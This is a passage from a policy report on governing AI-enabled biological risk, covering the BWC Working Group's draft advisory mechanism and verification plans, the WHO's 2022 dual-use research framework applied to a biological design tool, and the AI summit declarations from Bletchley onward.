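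**Codes of conduct and experts.** China wanted the report to endorse the Tianjin guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct. The United States argued for endorsement in 2022. In December 2025 it refused unless the text also mentioned other guidelines, and in August 2026 it proposed deleting the sentence about them. China said it could not accept a verb weaker than "acknowledge", while Iran preferred "take note". In August the United States was also alone in opposing wording on the geographical and gender balance of the scientific experts.

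Russia had proposed that the annual confidence-building returns cover military laboratories that countries run abroad, and it wanted the report to say that states should consider existing proposals like its own. On the last day in August, Iran and the United States both asked for more time to work on a compromise. The group accepted a revised paragraph that afternoon, which completed that section of the report.

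### What the agreed percentages mean

From the end of 2025, the draft used green for text that delegations had agreed in formal session, yellow for text they had agreed in informal talks, and no colour for the rest. The Chair and the secretariat gave running totals, and CBW Events and its later reports record all of them.

| When | Share of the draft agreed | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
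| 12 December 2025, end of the seventh session | about half | green |
| 9 February 2026, start of the eighth session | roughly 60% | green and yellow |
| 11 February 2026 | about 70% | green |
| 13 February 2026, end of the eighth session | 75% | green and yellow |
| 18 August 2026, second day of the ninth session | 90.6% | green |
| After the ninth session | 93.5% | green and yellow |

The trend is real, and the jump between February and August reflects monthly informal meetings as well as the days in Geneva. But the figures mix two measures, and the draft's length kept changing. A paragraph about meeting dates also counts as much as one about verification. Meyer warned in February that the remaining quarter "may be the most difficult parts".

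Yellow text was the less secure of the two. On the first day of the ninth session, delegations reopened several paragraphs that they or their colleagues had accepted in informal talks. The Chair asked them why they sent delegates to informal talks at all.

Green text is provisional as well. Delegations agreed it *ad referendum*, a routine diplomatic procedure in which they accept parts of a document on the assumption that they will later accept the whole. If the whole document fails, no government is bound by the parts it accepted. A delegation can therefore agree to 99% of the text and still block the whole document over the last paragraph. If the group adopts its report, the text goes to the Review Conference, where Guthrie expects governments to reopen it before they decide. The 93.5% figure therefore shows that most of the drafting is done, not how many of the measures exist.

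Meyer was already concerned about what would happen after adoption. He told the ninth session that it might need to find ways for the 2027 conference to put parts of the package into effect immediately. Otherwise the conference might only start another process, whose results would have to wait for the Eleventh Review Conference in 2032.

Bencini addressed the group on 21 August, his last working day in Geneva. He praised its "huge progress" and said he remained optimistic, but warned that without agreement in December the whole process risked "imploding", which would put the treaty's members back where they stood in 2021. Guthrie had heard individual delegates wonder whether another forum might work better. He suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and has no equivalent of Article X to bargain over.

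On 4 December 2026, the Working Group had five of its sixty working days left, and the outcome was still open. Its tenth and last planned session was scheduled for 7 to 11 December. The Meeting of States Parties was to follow from 14 to 16 December and choose the dates of the Review Conference.

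## The draft agreement and the trials of its science advice

On 1 October 2025, Meyer circulated the BWC Working Group's 33-page *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), from which the text that delegations hoped to finish in December 2026 developed. The report's first annex contains recommendations on the seven topics of the group's mandate. The other two annexes are draft decisions that a conference could adopt as they stand, one to create the cooperation mechanism and the other to create the science and technology advisory mechanism.

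The document and its annexes do not contain the term "artificial intelligence". The nearest phrase is "emerging and converging technologies", which appears in two of the paragraphs on science. Diplomats usually use "converging" to describe fields that mix biology with chemistry, engineering or computing, so the phrase covers AI.

The secretariat issued several revisions of the draft during the August 2026 session and circulated the seventh, Rev.7, on 27 August. None of the changes that CBW Events describes added a reference to AI. The United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an unofficial transcript made by speech-recognition software, records Meyer reading out a new version of the advisory mechanism's main task on 18 August. The task was still to report on "developments relevant to the Convention". Neither source reproduces all of Rev.7, so it may mention AI, but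 that would be surprising because several delegations had asked for wording that named no technology.

The verbs that set out governments' duties in the draft matter more than the absence of the term "artificial intelligence". Replacing "emerging and converging technologies" with "artificial intelligence" throughout would leave those duties unchanged.

### The paragraphs on science

All the recommendations in the first annex begin with the formula that states parties should "consider and take action on" the measures that follow. The seven paragraphs on science use "encouraged" five times and "invited", "welcome", "should" and "task" once each.

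Under paragraph 8, states are "encouraged" to promote responsible conduct among scientists through voluntary codes, ethics teaching and awareness-raising. In paragraph 9 they "welcome" the Tianjin guidelines as one useful model for such codes, though delegations were still arguing over that verb in August 2026. Paragraph 10 covers AI most plainly. States are "encouraged to maintain continuous vigilance" over emerging and converging technologies, and "invited" to share their national approaches in working papers and presentations. They are also encouraged to explore "practical measures for national governance of biological security", alone or together. A government that took none of these steps would break no commitment.

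Paragraph 11 encourages more voluntary sharing of "reflections" on opportunities and risks. Paragraph 12, on early warning, encourages states to make "voluntary use" of horizon scanning, the systematic search for technologies that could become dangerous. The word "voluntary" is redundant here, since encouragement does not bind states.

Paragraph 13 comes closest to imposing a duty. Under it, states "should take into account national circumstances and relevant international instruments" while developing "necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the misuse of biology arising from these technologies. Read literally, the sentence recommends only that states consider those circumstances and instruments, and treats the development of those measures as already under way.

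That assumption could be useful to a lawyer because the words "necessary measures" and "prohibit and prevent" come from Article IV. If a Review Conference adopted paragraph 13, a government could cite it as a recent, agreed understanding that Article IV extends to misuse made possible by new technology, and use it to support regulating a dangerous AI model under the BWC. But the paragraph does not specify what any measure should contain, and "as appropriate" leaves the choice to each government.

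Paragraph 14 is firmer because it would "task" a specific body, the Implementation Support Unit, with helping states obtain the views of a regionally diverse set of scientific experts, possibly through panel sessions. The unit has four staff and would have to do this "within existing mandates and available resources", so it could probably do little. A panel on AI would inform diplomats without placing limits on anyone. States could see from the unit's annual report whether it had held any panels.

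### National laws and verification

A law on AI and biology would most naturally fall under the draft's section on national implementation. Under paragraph 33, states "should be encouraged" to strengthen, review and update their laws, policies and regulations on the oversight of dual-use materials, technologies and science. This is weaker than saying that states should update them. Under paragraph 36, states should be encouraged to "encourage relevant actors, including private laboratories and research institutions" to keep high standards of safety and security. The paragraph does not name AI developers, though the word "including" leaves room for them.

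In February 2026, delegations agreed on a version of one paragraph in this section that Meyer described as "significantly streamlined", according to the meeting transcript (United Nations, 2026). Nothing said at the meeting suggests that anyone turned the encouragement into a requirement.

The cooperation mechanism in the second annex might do more for national law than the section on national law does. One purpose of its programme is to strengthen implementation of Articles III and IV, including measures to "prevent misuse of biology". A government that wanted to regulate biological design tools but lacked the expertise could therefore apply for help. The money would come from a voluntary fund, and a steering group of 20 states, working by consensus in the October version, would recommend which projects to pay for. A project could lead to a safeguard in one country, but only if that country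 asked for help.

On verification, the draft would set up another working group open to all states. Its mandate is to develop measures, "including possible legally-binding measures", that build confidence in compliance and detect and deter violations. The list of subjects is substantial:

- approaches to verification both on site and at a distance
- mandatory declarations
- ways to investigate alleged violations quickly
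- a possible permanent organisation for the treaty
- scientific developments that could make verification more or less effective

AI fits easily under the last of these as a tool for verification, but much less well as something to be verified, because paragraph 23 requires any measure to be "clearly tied to specific obligations under the Convention" and the BWC contains no specific obligation about AI models. The August 2026 session tied the subject matter even more closely to the existing ban. According to a United Nations transcript of 21 August, delegations accepted three sub-paragraphs that follow the structure of Article I: prohibited activities, then agents and toxins with their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery. The Dutch diplomat who presented them said the drafters had tried not to prescribe too much of what experts should discuss. An expert could still argue that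 designing a weapon with AI is a prohibited activity, but a general-purpose model with a peaceful use would remain outside the three sub-paragraphs.

The section on confidence-building also proposes a review of the annual information forms, starting at the Tenth Review Conference. The review could change existing forms or add new ones. If states agreed to add a form on AI, each government would have to say what it did about testing models. CBW Events does not report that anyone proposed such a form in August 2026.

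None of these provisions was in force in 2026. The table sets the October 2025 wording against the other three questions.

| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance over new technologies (paragraph 10) | States | Nothing definite | Nobody |
| Measures against misuse (paragraph 13) | States | Take their circumstances into account while developing measures | Nobody |
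| Expert views (paragraph 14) | Implementation Support Unit | Help states obtain views, within existing resources | States, from the unit's annual report |
| Laws on dual-use technology (paragraph 33) | States | Nothing definite | Nobody |
| Verification group (paragraphs 21–32) | States | Meet, and adopt a report by consensus | States, at a later conference |
| Advisory mechanism (third annex) | Experts appointed by states | Report on topics assigned to them | States |

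The draft generally sets definite requirements only for meetings and reports, and leaves governments to decide what to do about the danger itself. The best argument for it is therefore the advisory mechanism, which would be the first standing body under the BWC responsible for telling governments what a technology such as AI means for the treaty.

### How the advisory mechanism would work

The third annex of the BWC Working Group's October draft describes two permanent bodies of experts and a way to create temporary ones. In a normal year, the work would go like this:

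1. The Review Conference has already chosen broad themes, by consensus. The annual Meeting of States Parties may assign specific topics within them.
2. The Review Group, to which every state may nominate one expert, meets for four days. It writes a general review of the topics.
3. The Reporting Committee of 25 experts takes up the review in two meetings of three days each. It writes a report with findings and recommendations.
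4. The next Meeting of States Parties receives both documents.

Under the October draft, governments would have 60 days after receiving a letter of invitation to name their experts. In August 2026 delegations agreed that the group would start work once the 60 days had passed, so a government that named nobody could not delay the group.

The Review Conference would choose the committee's members from candidates nominated by states, seeking a range of scientific fields and regions and a balance of men and women. Members would serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. A chairperson and two vice-chairpersons would lead both bodies. In October 2025, the plan was for the Meeting of States Parties to appoint these three each year. By August 2026, the text called for the Review Group to choose them from among its own members.

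The committee could recommend a temporary working group of up to 15 people, some from outside the mechanism, to study a subject in more depth. This is the part of the mechanism best suited to AI, because such a group could bring in specialists and finish in a set time. But the October draft made these groups hard to start. The chairperson would first propose the group to all states under a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects in writing before a deadline. The list of members would then go through a second silence procedure. A single government could therefore stop a study of AI at either stage without speaking in a meeting. The group would also need funding. On 20 August 2026, delegations agreed a paragraph on creating these groups, with the wording that they "may be established for a specific time".

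The draft decision gives the mechanism no "decision-making authority", but it could advise on a wide range of matters, including technologies that pose a significant risk and "developments in national and international governance of science and technology". The second item would allow the committee to examine whether governments should make companies test AI models for biological dangers, and to recommend such a requirement. Governments would be free to ignore the advice, although it would come from experts they had appointed.

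Under the October draft, the mechanism can propose a topic, and members can put any item within its mandate on the agenda, which could let the experts take up AI on their own initiative. The version shown on screen on 18 August 2026 was more restrictive. The Review Group would discuss topics assigned by the Review Conference and any others "approved by state parties", and the mechanism would report to states "upon their request". Delegations reworked and agreed the paragraph on topics three days later. If states must approve each addition by consensus, a government with a large AI industry, or one that expects restrictions on its access to technology, could keep AI off the list.

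The committee might also lack expertise on AI. Under the October draft, its members should come from research institutions, universities, "biological industry companies", and defence and military organisations. AI companies are not on the list, although some of the people who know most about what chatbots can do in biology work for them. A temporary group could invite such people, but they would probably have a financial interest in its conclusions, so the rules on conflicts of interest matter.

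Those rules became weaker during the negotiation. Under the October 2025 draft, members had to disclose any conflict of interest at once, the chairperson could ask them to stand aside, and a breach of the code of conduct could lead to dismissal. The August 2026 version required them to submit a statement to the secretariat, but Meyer pointed out that it set no consequence for lying. "There is no teeth in this," he told delegates. Germany replied that earlier drafts had covered this, but negotiators had deleted the language. India suggested making the statements voluntary. Canada and the United States defended disclosure, saying that experts with relevant experience often have conflicts and that readers of their advice should know about them. Delegates had not agreed on the paragraph when the meeting moved on.

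### Reports every year or every five years

The longest argument about the mechanism on 18 August was over who would receive its reports. Meyer asked whether he could remove the brackets in a paragraph on the committee's annual report, and nobody objected. Several delegations had thought he was deleting the bracketed words, "for consideration by the review conference", and then discovered that he had kept them. With those words in place, experts would have written an annual report for a conference that meets every five years.

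The United Kingdom said that a body meant to advise on emerging science would not be useful if it held back its annual reports and delivered five at once. Singapore, Germany and Panama also wanted yearly reporting. Russia cited Article XII of the treaty, under which the Review Conference takes account of new scientific developments, and argued that the reports should go to that conference. After half an hour, Meyer restored the earlier text.

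The next day, a small group led by Pakistan found a solution: the Review Group would report to states every year, and the Review Conference would get a compilation covering all five years. CBW Events reports that delegations agreed on the three paragraphs concerned. For AI this was probably the most useful change of the week, because a five-year-old assessment of what chatbots can do would be of little use. However, the 25 specialists' work would reach governments indirectly, through a larger body to which every country can nominate a member.

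That larger body's decision rule will determine how far it could dilute the advice. The October draft has both bodies adopt their reports by consensus, "including different and any minority views". According to CBW Events, many supporters of consensus reports accepted in February 2026 that experts could write a "some say this, some say that" report. If that understanding survives, a minority could not suppress a finding that AI models give real help to weapon makers, but it could add a dissent that a reluctant government could quote. The words "by consensus" were still in brackets in several paragraphs at the end of the August session.

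The wording on the balance of regions and sexes among the experts was also unresolved. According to a United Nations transcript, Pakistan presented a compromise on the final afternoon, and Spain, Panama, Uganda, Cuba and Togo objected that it weakened language the United Nations had used for years. At the same meeting, states agreed on two paragraphs about how they would form the committee. If a member left early, the secretariat would tell all states, and they would choose a replacement informally, possibly online, to save the cost of a meeting.

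### Seven staff, or perhaps ten

The Implementation Support Unit would do all of this work. The October draft would make the temporary post created in 2022 permanent, giving the unit four staff, and add three more for a total of "seven staff members". The new staff would support the advisory mechanism, the cooperation mechanism and everything else in the first annex.

The third annex does not match these numbers, because it provides for "three dedicated full-time staff positions" to support the advisory mechanism alone. If these are the same three posts, the cooperation mechanism would have no staff; if they are additional, the unit would have ten people. In February 2026 Meyer kept the figures in square brackets until states had a clearer idea of the resources needed, and one delegation refused to accept a number for the advisory mechanism until it knew how many staff the cooperation mechanism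 would have.

Neither annex assigns a post to AI. Even at the larger figure, three people would organise meetings, handle nominations and prepare papers for two expert bodies covering all the life sciences. They could not run their own tests of AI models, only read those carried out by others.

In February, states agreed on part of the funding, CBW Events reports. They would pay for the Reporting Committee's experts from assessed contributions, the fixed shares that every state party owes, and for temporary groups from a mix of assessed and voluntary contributions. Canada accepted the first decision with the reservation that it did not want to pay for experts who turned out to be, in effect, government representatives.

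### The Trieste simulation

Scientists had already tried out a body of this kind with AI as its subject. The InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a worldwide network of science academies, reported on a "proof-of-concept" simulation in Trieste, Italy, in which participants acted as an advisory body to the BWC and one contributor took the role of "Science Advisor". The participants discussed what AI might mean for biosecurity and international cooperation, both as a whole group and in two breakout groups.

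The group first had to settle what it meant by AI. Speakers described it as a collective term for several fields, including machine learning, natural language processing, computer vision and robotics, and noted that it has no official definition. Some would also include data and hardware. In its report, the InterAcademy Partnership highlights biological design software and large language models that can analyse vast amounts of biological data as relevant to the BWC, and judges that such technologies might transform both the life sciences and biosecurity.

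Participants in the exercise "informally endorsed" a record of their discussion but did not try to make recommendations to governments, which are much harder to agree on. The organisers had also chosen AI as the topic in advance, so nobody had to persuade 189 states to put it on the agenda. The simulation is decent evidence that experts can hold an orderly discussion of AI under the treaty and write down the result. It does not show whether a real body could choose a topic, appoint members and agree on what governments should do, the steps where it is most likely to fail.

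It also shows how quickly such a record goes out of date. The rules on AI cited in the report include the American executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the body being simulated could have held its first meeting.

### The timetable

The idea of regular science advice is older than the Working Group. The Trieste report refers to a 2020 working paper on an advisory process for the BWC and to a June 2021 study of review mechanisms by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The Ninth Review Conference decided in December 2022 to develop a mechanism, and the Tenth could create one in 2027 at the earliest.

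Advice would take longer because, under the October draft, the Review Group would meet within 90 days of the conference, and the committee would then need to hold its two meetings before the next Meeting of States Parties. If the conference takes place late in the year, as the last one did, that Meeting of States Parties would probably be in December 2028. The first annual report would then arrive about six years after the decision to develop the mechanism. An earlier conference might save some months if states arranged a meeting to receive the report. If a special conference had adopted the mechanism in 2025, as many delegations wanted, the first report could have been ready by the end of 2026.

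If the Tenth Review Conference only starts another process, as Meyer feared, the Eleventh could create the mechanism in about 2032. On the same schedule, the mechanism's first report would come in 2033, about eleven years after the original decision.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, found in 2026 that the leading AI model changed at a median interval of about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about seven times during one annual reporting cycle and roughly 45 times between December 2022 and December 2028. The second figure is only illustrative, because a median does not convert exactly into a count and a new leader is not always better at biology. Even so, with a committee that meets for six days a year, the mechanism could not assess each important model before its release or soon afterwards.

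An annual report could still be useful on questions that last for years, such as whether governments should require testing, what a test should measure, and how to treat design tools that anyone can download. The work on verification would be even slower. The proposed group would meet for perhaps 20 days a year and submit its recommendations to the Eleventh Review Conference, unless states called a special conference sooner.

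The advisory mechanism's mandate would last only until the next Review Conference, which would decide whether to renew it. In August 2026 delegations agreed on the paragraph about renewal, except for the words "by consensus". Even without those words, Review Conferences work by consensus, so one government might be able to end the mechanism in 2032, after four or five annual reports.

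## World Health Organization guidance and its uptake

In September 2022, the WHO published its guidance on dual-use research, the *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*. This was six months before the BWC Working Group first met and about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The framework advises governments, scientists, research institutions, funders, publishers and companies, and the WHO was still recommending it in February 2026. It mentions AI several times in describing how biology is changing, but not in any of its checklists.

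The WHO has dealt with biological weapons since 1969, when the World Health Assembly passed a resolution on the subject. Its 2010 guidance on responsible research covered infectious agents and toxins, and in 2022 it extended the guidance to the rest of the life sciences and overlapping fields. Five working groups of outside experts supplied much of the new text, and Daniel Feakes of the BWC's Implementation Support Unit sat on one. The WHO then took public comments for three weeks and sent the draft to reviewers.

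### Values, tools and six steps

The framework covers *biorisk*, the chance that an accident, an unintended effect or deliberate misuse of the life sciences harms people, animals, plants or the environment. The WHO divides biorisk management into biosafety (preventing accidental exposure and release), laboratory biosecurity (preventing theft and misuse of agents, equipment, data and skills) and oversight of dual-use research. AI misuse fits best under the third, which countries have developed least. In 2022, many countries had biosafety laws and several had biosecurity laws, but few had laws that explicitly covered dual-use research.

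The WHO says decision-makers should start from nine values: health, safety and security; responsible stewardship of science; integrity; fairness; openness, transparency, honesty and accountability; inclusiveness and collaboration; social justice; intergenerational justice; and public education, engagement and empowerment. Each value comes with commitments, some fairly concrete. Under stewardship, for instance, reviewers from several disciplines should ask whether a project's risks are proportionate to its benefits, whether a less risky form of the research would do as well, and whether to change the design or the publication plan. Under openness, scientists should make their findings accessible, although in rare cases a risk assessment may justify withholding some information. The WHO accepts that these values can conflict and offers no general rule for choosing between them.

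The framework then describes tools that ten kinds of actor could use, from codes of ethics to national legislation. Seven of the ten also get a checklist, and each checklist follows the same six steps:

1. Collect information about the risks and benefits.
2. Identify the values and goals involved.
3. Work out who else has a part in managing the risk.
4. Choose tools to reduce it.
5. Put them into practice.
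6. Review the results and adapt.

Governments apply these steps to the whole country, asking whether they have laws or guidelines on each part of biorisk, whether they keep an inventory of dual-use research, whether anyone audits laboratories, and whether people who report unsafe work are protected. Research institutions ask whether they agree with their scientists' risk assessments, who may see sensitive information, and whether a committee oversees the work.

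Funders consider whether to make applicants assess the risk of misuse, and whether to require precautions throughout a project. They also ask whether a researcher who withholds a dangerous result would lose out on later grants. Publishers decide how to identify a risky manuscript and whether to publish it in full, delay it or publish it alongside opinion papers.

Nearly every item in the WHO's checklists is a question or a general consideration. A government could answer "no" to every question and still have completed the checklist. The WHO calls the checklists neither exhaustive nor prescriptive, and says the framework as a whole does not set specific standards.

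### The passages on AI

In its most specific passage on AI, the WHO warns that AI drug discovery tools could also identify toxic molecules. It cites a paper from early 2022 that concerns chemicals, not living organisms. The researchers took a model that normally searched for drug candidates with low toxicity and reversed the goal. According to Chan and colleagues, the model listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours, some known agents and some new.

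Elsewhere the WHO names AI, along with chemistry and nanotechnology, as a field converging with biology, and warns that existing rules may not cover the risks where these fields meet. It criticises the usual idea of dual-use research for concentrating on dangerous pathogens and leaving out neighbouring fields such as AI. A reading list on assessment methods includes a 2020 paper by O'Brien and Nelson on AI and biotechnology. Other passages cover different dangers, such as cyberattacks and fake video.

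None of these passages describes a chatbot that coaches a novice or a model that writes DNA sequences, which is understandable given the date. The general warning was good, but the WHO did not carry it over into the parts of the framework that people would use. Its examples of private companies are drug makers, biotechnology and agricultural firms, gene synthesis companies, research consultancies and equipment suppliers. An AI developer would have to infer from these examples that the framework applies to it, or write its own checklist, as the WHO suggests for groups that lack one.

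### A biological design tool in the six steps

Suppose a university laboratory has a public grant to train a model that designs viral proteins for vaccines. The team plans to publish a paper and put the model's weights online for anyone to download.

According to the checklist for scientists, the team should assess the risk before starting, including whether its data and methods could help someone cause harm and whether a different design would be safer. It might decide to leave some viral sequences out of the training data. The WHO refers to earlier work that can help with the assessment, such as a 2004 report by the US National Research Council, which listed seven kinds of experiment that deserve review before they begin. They include making a vaccine ineffective and making a pathogen spread more easily. The team could use the list to check whether its model would help a user do any of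 these things.

The framework does not explain how to find this out or how much help would be too much, so a team could carry out the step either by testing its model for months or by writing a paragraph saying that it foresees no problem. Nobody else had settled these questions by 2026 either. Chan and colleagues write that developers and policymakers still lack clear, consistently applied boundaries for the capabilities that create the greatest risk.

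In the second step, the values conflict. Releasing the weights would serve openness and social justice, since laboratories in poorer countries could then use the model without paying, but withholding them would serve security. The WHO leaves the decision to the team but wants them to make it through an open and accountable process.

In the third step, the team would list who else is involved, including the university, the funder, the journal, companies that make synthetic DNA and perhaps a ministry. It would have to identify for itself the website that hosts the model's weights and the strangers who may retrain them.

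Most of the practical advice comes at the fourth step. A university committee can review the plan, the funder can make precautions a condition of the grant, and the journal can ask for changes to the paper, so several people have a reason to raise the question of a model's release. The options could include publishing everything, keeping the weights on a server and vetting the users, or publishing only the paper. But the advice on publication suits a manuscript better than a model, because a journal can delay a paper but the authors may have posted the weights months before they submitted it.

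DNA companies are a second line of defence, and the WHO's checklist for the private sector includes whether a firm can verify that its customers are genuine. Members of an industry consortium also compare orders with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins. In one of the framework's scenarios, a graduate student orders viral DNA from a cheaper supplier outside the consortium, and the WHO notes that about a fifth of suppliers were outside it. Screening has often relied on similarity to known dangerous sequences, but Chan and colleagues point out that an AI tool can design a sequence that works in the same way and looks different. The framework does not deal with this problem.

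In the fifth step, the team puts the chosen measures into practice, which requires money, a realistic timetable and support from the others involved. The framework does not assign the cost of testing to anyone.

The sixth step, regular review, works well for a laboratory project that the team can stop or a model on its own server, but badly for weights that thousands of people have downloaded. If outsiders restored part of an ability that the team had removed, the team could revise its precautions only for later versions. Researchers did this with Evo 2 by retraining it on data from 110 viruses.

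The six steps do not require anyone outside the laboratory to approve the release, though the grant, the university's rules or national law may. The framework helps by making the team consider misuse before training the model, when the team has the most choices.

### WHO texts since 2022

The WHO later set up a technical advisory group on dual-use research, which helped prepare *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026). This supplement to the framework came out on 5 February 2026. It gives more advice to groups that the framework had treated briefly, including laboratory leaders, biodefence scientists, companies and young people. The supplement says that science often moves faster than regulators can. It does not mention AI, although AI developers would have been an obvious group to add by then.

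In 2024 the WHO replaced its 2006 guidance on laboratory biosecurity, which covers the protection of pathogens, equipment and information. The new guidance could make it harder for someone with an AI-generated plan to steal a pathogen or misuse a laboratory. It is written for people who run and regulate laboratories, so it offers little help to a company deciding whether to release an AI model.

The World Health Assembly also adopted a resolution on laboratory biological risk in 2024. It urges member states to strengthen laboratory biosafety and biosecurity but, like other Assembly recommendations, is not binding.

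The WHO's January 2024 guidance on large AI models in health makes more than 40 recommendations on medical uses of AI, including diagnosis, patients' own use of chatbots, and medical research. One of the more definite recommendations is that governments require independent audits after a model's release if it is used on a large scale, with attention to data protection and human rights. Such an audit could include a test for dangerous biological assistance, but the guidance is intended to protect patients and users.

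The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 is the only one of these texts that can bind states. Its article on prevention lists managing biological risk in laboratories as one of the subjects for national plans. It sets no rule for AI models. Countries could not sign it until the Assembly also adopted an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the benefits from them. It needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

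### Evidence of uptake

The best evidence that countries had adopted the 2022 framework would be a law or funding rule that cites it, or officials who say they changed one because of it. The framework describes several national systems, but these existed before September 2022 and the WHO drew on them, so they are not evidence of adoption. Canada requires private as well as public laboratories to assess the dual-use risks of their research. Organisations in the United Kingdom that carry out genetic modification must have an internal committee to review the risks. France has had an advisory council on biosecurity since 2015, and the Netherlands has a Biosecurity Office.

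In its 2026 supplement, the WHO explains what governments "can" do with the framework but names none that has done it, and it describes no pilots or surveys. The only current practice it describes is in publishing, where many editors and publishers voluntarily assess manuscripts for misuse, but inconsistently and without an international standard. Even this practice is hard to attribute to the framework, because a group of journal editors had already issued a statement on the subject in 2003.

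There is more evidence of promotion than of adoption. Cozier (2022) reported the framework's launch to a scientific society's readers in *WHO Framework sets out to mitigate risks and unlock benefits*. The International Science Council, whose representatives helped to produce the framework, says it continues to "support and amplify" it. The WHO also offers an online course on dual-use research. The WHO regards ignorance of misuse as a basic problem, and these efforts may well have persuaded some scientists to think about it, but they do not show that any institution changed its rules.

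The WHO promised practical toolkits when it published the framework. More than three years later, the supplement still listed the main toolkit for governments, the Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool, as "forthcoming".

Two existing measures could help track progress. One is the Joint External Evaluation, in which countries volunteer to have outside experts assess how well they can prevent, detect and respond to health threats. The other is the Global Health Security Index, a civil-society ranking of national preparedness. Either might show that more countries had begun to oversee laboratories or dual-use research, but it would be hard to tell from these measures whether the framework was the reason. The 2021 edition of the index predates the framework, so it can serve only as a baseline.

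The WHO said in 2022 that it would evaluate the evidence about three to five years after publication, between September 2025 and September 2027. The supplement appeared within that period and cites no evaluation. Some organisations may still have used the framework. A ministry can copy a checklist without telling the WHO, and the supplement was meant to give advice, not to report progress. Still, the supplement included no example of adoption after more than three years, although the WHO had more reason than any other organisation to publicise one.

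In the meantime, the WHO lost its longtime largest funder, the United States, which gave notice of withdrawal in January 2025 and left a year later. In May 2025 member states approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than the WHO had first proposed. Neither the framework nor the supplement offers evidence that these events explain the missing toolkit. Work on the toolkit had begun more than two years before the United States gave notice, and the WHO published the supplement two weeks after the withdrawal took effect.

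### Should a health agency only advise?

The WHO defends a voluntary framework mainly by arguing that countries start from very different places. Some have elaborate oversight, others have none, and poor countries must weigh a possible misuse of biology against diseases that are killing people now. A single standard would probably be too weak for countries with elaborate oversight or too expensive for poor ones. General advice also goes out of date more slowly than a list of pathogens or techniques, as several BWC delegations argued about their own draft. For example, the framework's questions fit biological design tools reasonably well.

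The WHO depends on governments to report outbreaks promptly and let its experts in, and they might become less willing to do so if it also policed their laboratories. Voluntary advice can still become normal practice. Laboratories around the world use the WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual*, now in its fourth edition, although it too is voluntary.

Critics can respond that the WHO's own framework attributes poor oversight partly to a lack of incentives and of national legislation, and that voluntary advice supplies neither. The people most likely to follow such advice are those who were already careful. Chan and colleagues list weak enforcement and inadequate funding among the difficulties faced by international committees that have tried to write guidelines against the misuse of biotechnology.

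The biosafety manual is also a less encouraging precedent than it looks. Laboratory workers have a strong personal interest in not infecting themselves, but a developer who releases a design tool bears very little of the risk that a stranger will misuse it, and may gain citations or customers by releasing it early.

The 2022 framework's vagueness on AI is a bigger weakness than its voluntary status. The critics are right about incentives, but only governments can change those, and the WHO has no obvious power to make them regulate AI models. It could make its advice more definite without making it binding, by specifying a test for biological design tools and a result above which developers should not publish the weights. Its guidance on large AI models suggests that it can write for AI companies and their regulators in this way.

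### The four questions applied

| Text | Is it in force? | Who must act? | What must they do about AI-enabled biological risk? | Who can check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use framework (2022) | Published, without legal force | Nobody | Nothing definite | Nobody, unless a government or funder arranges it |
| Laboratory biosecurity guidance (2024) | Published, without legal force | Nobody | Nothing definite about releasing models | National regulators, if they adopt it |
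| Assembly resolution on laboratory risk (2024) | Adopted as a recommendation | Nobody, though it urges states to act | Nothing definite about models | The WHO, from states' reports |
| Guidance on large AI models in health (2024) | Published, without legal force | Nobody | Nothing definite, since its subject is medical use | National regulators, if they adopt it |
| Pandemic Agreement (2025) | Only after 60 ratifications | States that ratify it | Nothing definite about models | The other parties, from national reports |

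None of the texts is an operative safeguard against AI-enabled biological risk. Unlike most of the BWC draft, the 2022 framework gives funders, universities, publishers and companies separate tasks, which makes it easier for one of them to act alone. One question for funders on the WHO's checklist, for example, is whether they can require precautions throughout a project. A national research council could do so by refusing to pay for a biological design model unless an independent group tests it for misuse, and by withholding the final instalment until it has seen the result. That would satisfy all four questions for the laboratories it funds, but it would not affect a company training the same model with its own money.

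## Summit declarations, the G7 code and United Nations resolutions

The early AI summits were concerned in large part with companies that train AI models with their own money and so are not bound by conditions on research grants. Governments met at four of these summits between November 2023 and February 2026. The summit texts were more specific about biology at the second summit than at the first, but did not mention it at the third and fourth. Over the four summits, the number of countries endorsing the texts more than tripled.

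| Summit | Words on biology | Who endorsed the text |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Concern about risks in "cybersecurity and biotechnology" | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Models could help non-state actors with "chemical or biological weapons" | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China |
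| Paris, February 2025 | None | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union, including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the United States, China and Russia |

China has therefore never signed a summit text that names biological weapons.

### Bletchley Park

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, uses the word "biotechnology" once and never mentions weapons. The governments wrote that they were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", referring to intentional misuse and loss of control of an AI system. This wording covers a terrorist who uses a chatbot to make a pathogen, but the governments did not have to agree that this was the danger they meant.

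The declaration covered both the most capable general-purpose models and "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm, which would include a dangerous biological design tool.

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies" in their own countries. They accepted that approaches might differ with national circumstances, so a government with no policy on biology could still claim to be following the declaration. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans. They agreed to meet again in 2024 but set no other dates.

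The Bletchley summit led to practical work, including the *International AI Safety Report*, whose writers later found that one edition a year was too slow. In the first interim update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted that several leading developers had released their most advanced models with extra safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

The United Kingdom also announced its AI Safety Institute at the summit, building on a taskforce it had set up earlier that year. In November 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had tested the model, including its biological abilities, before its release. Anthropic had given them access voluntarily, and neither institute had the power to stop the release.

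### The ministers at Seoul
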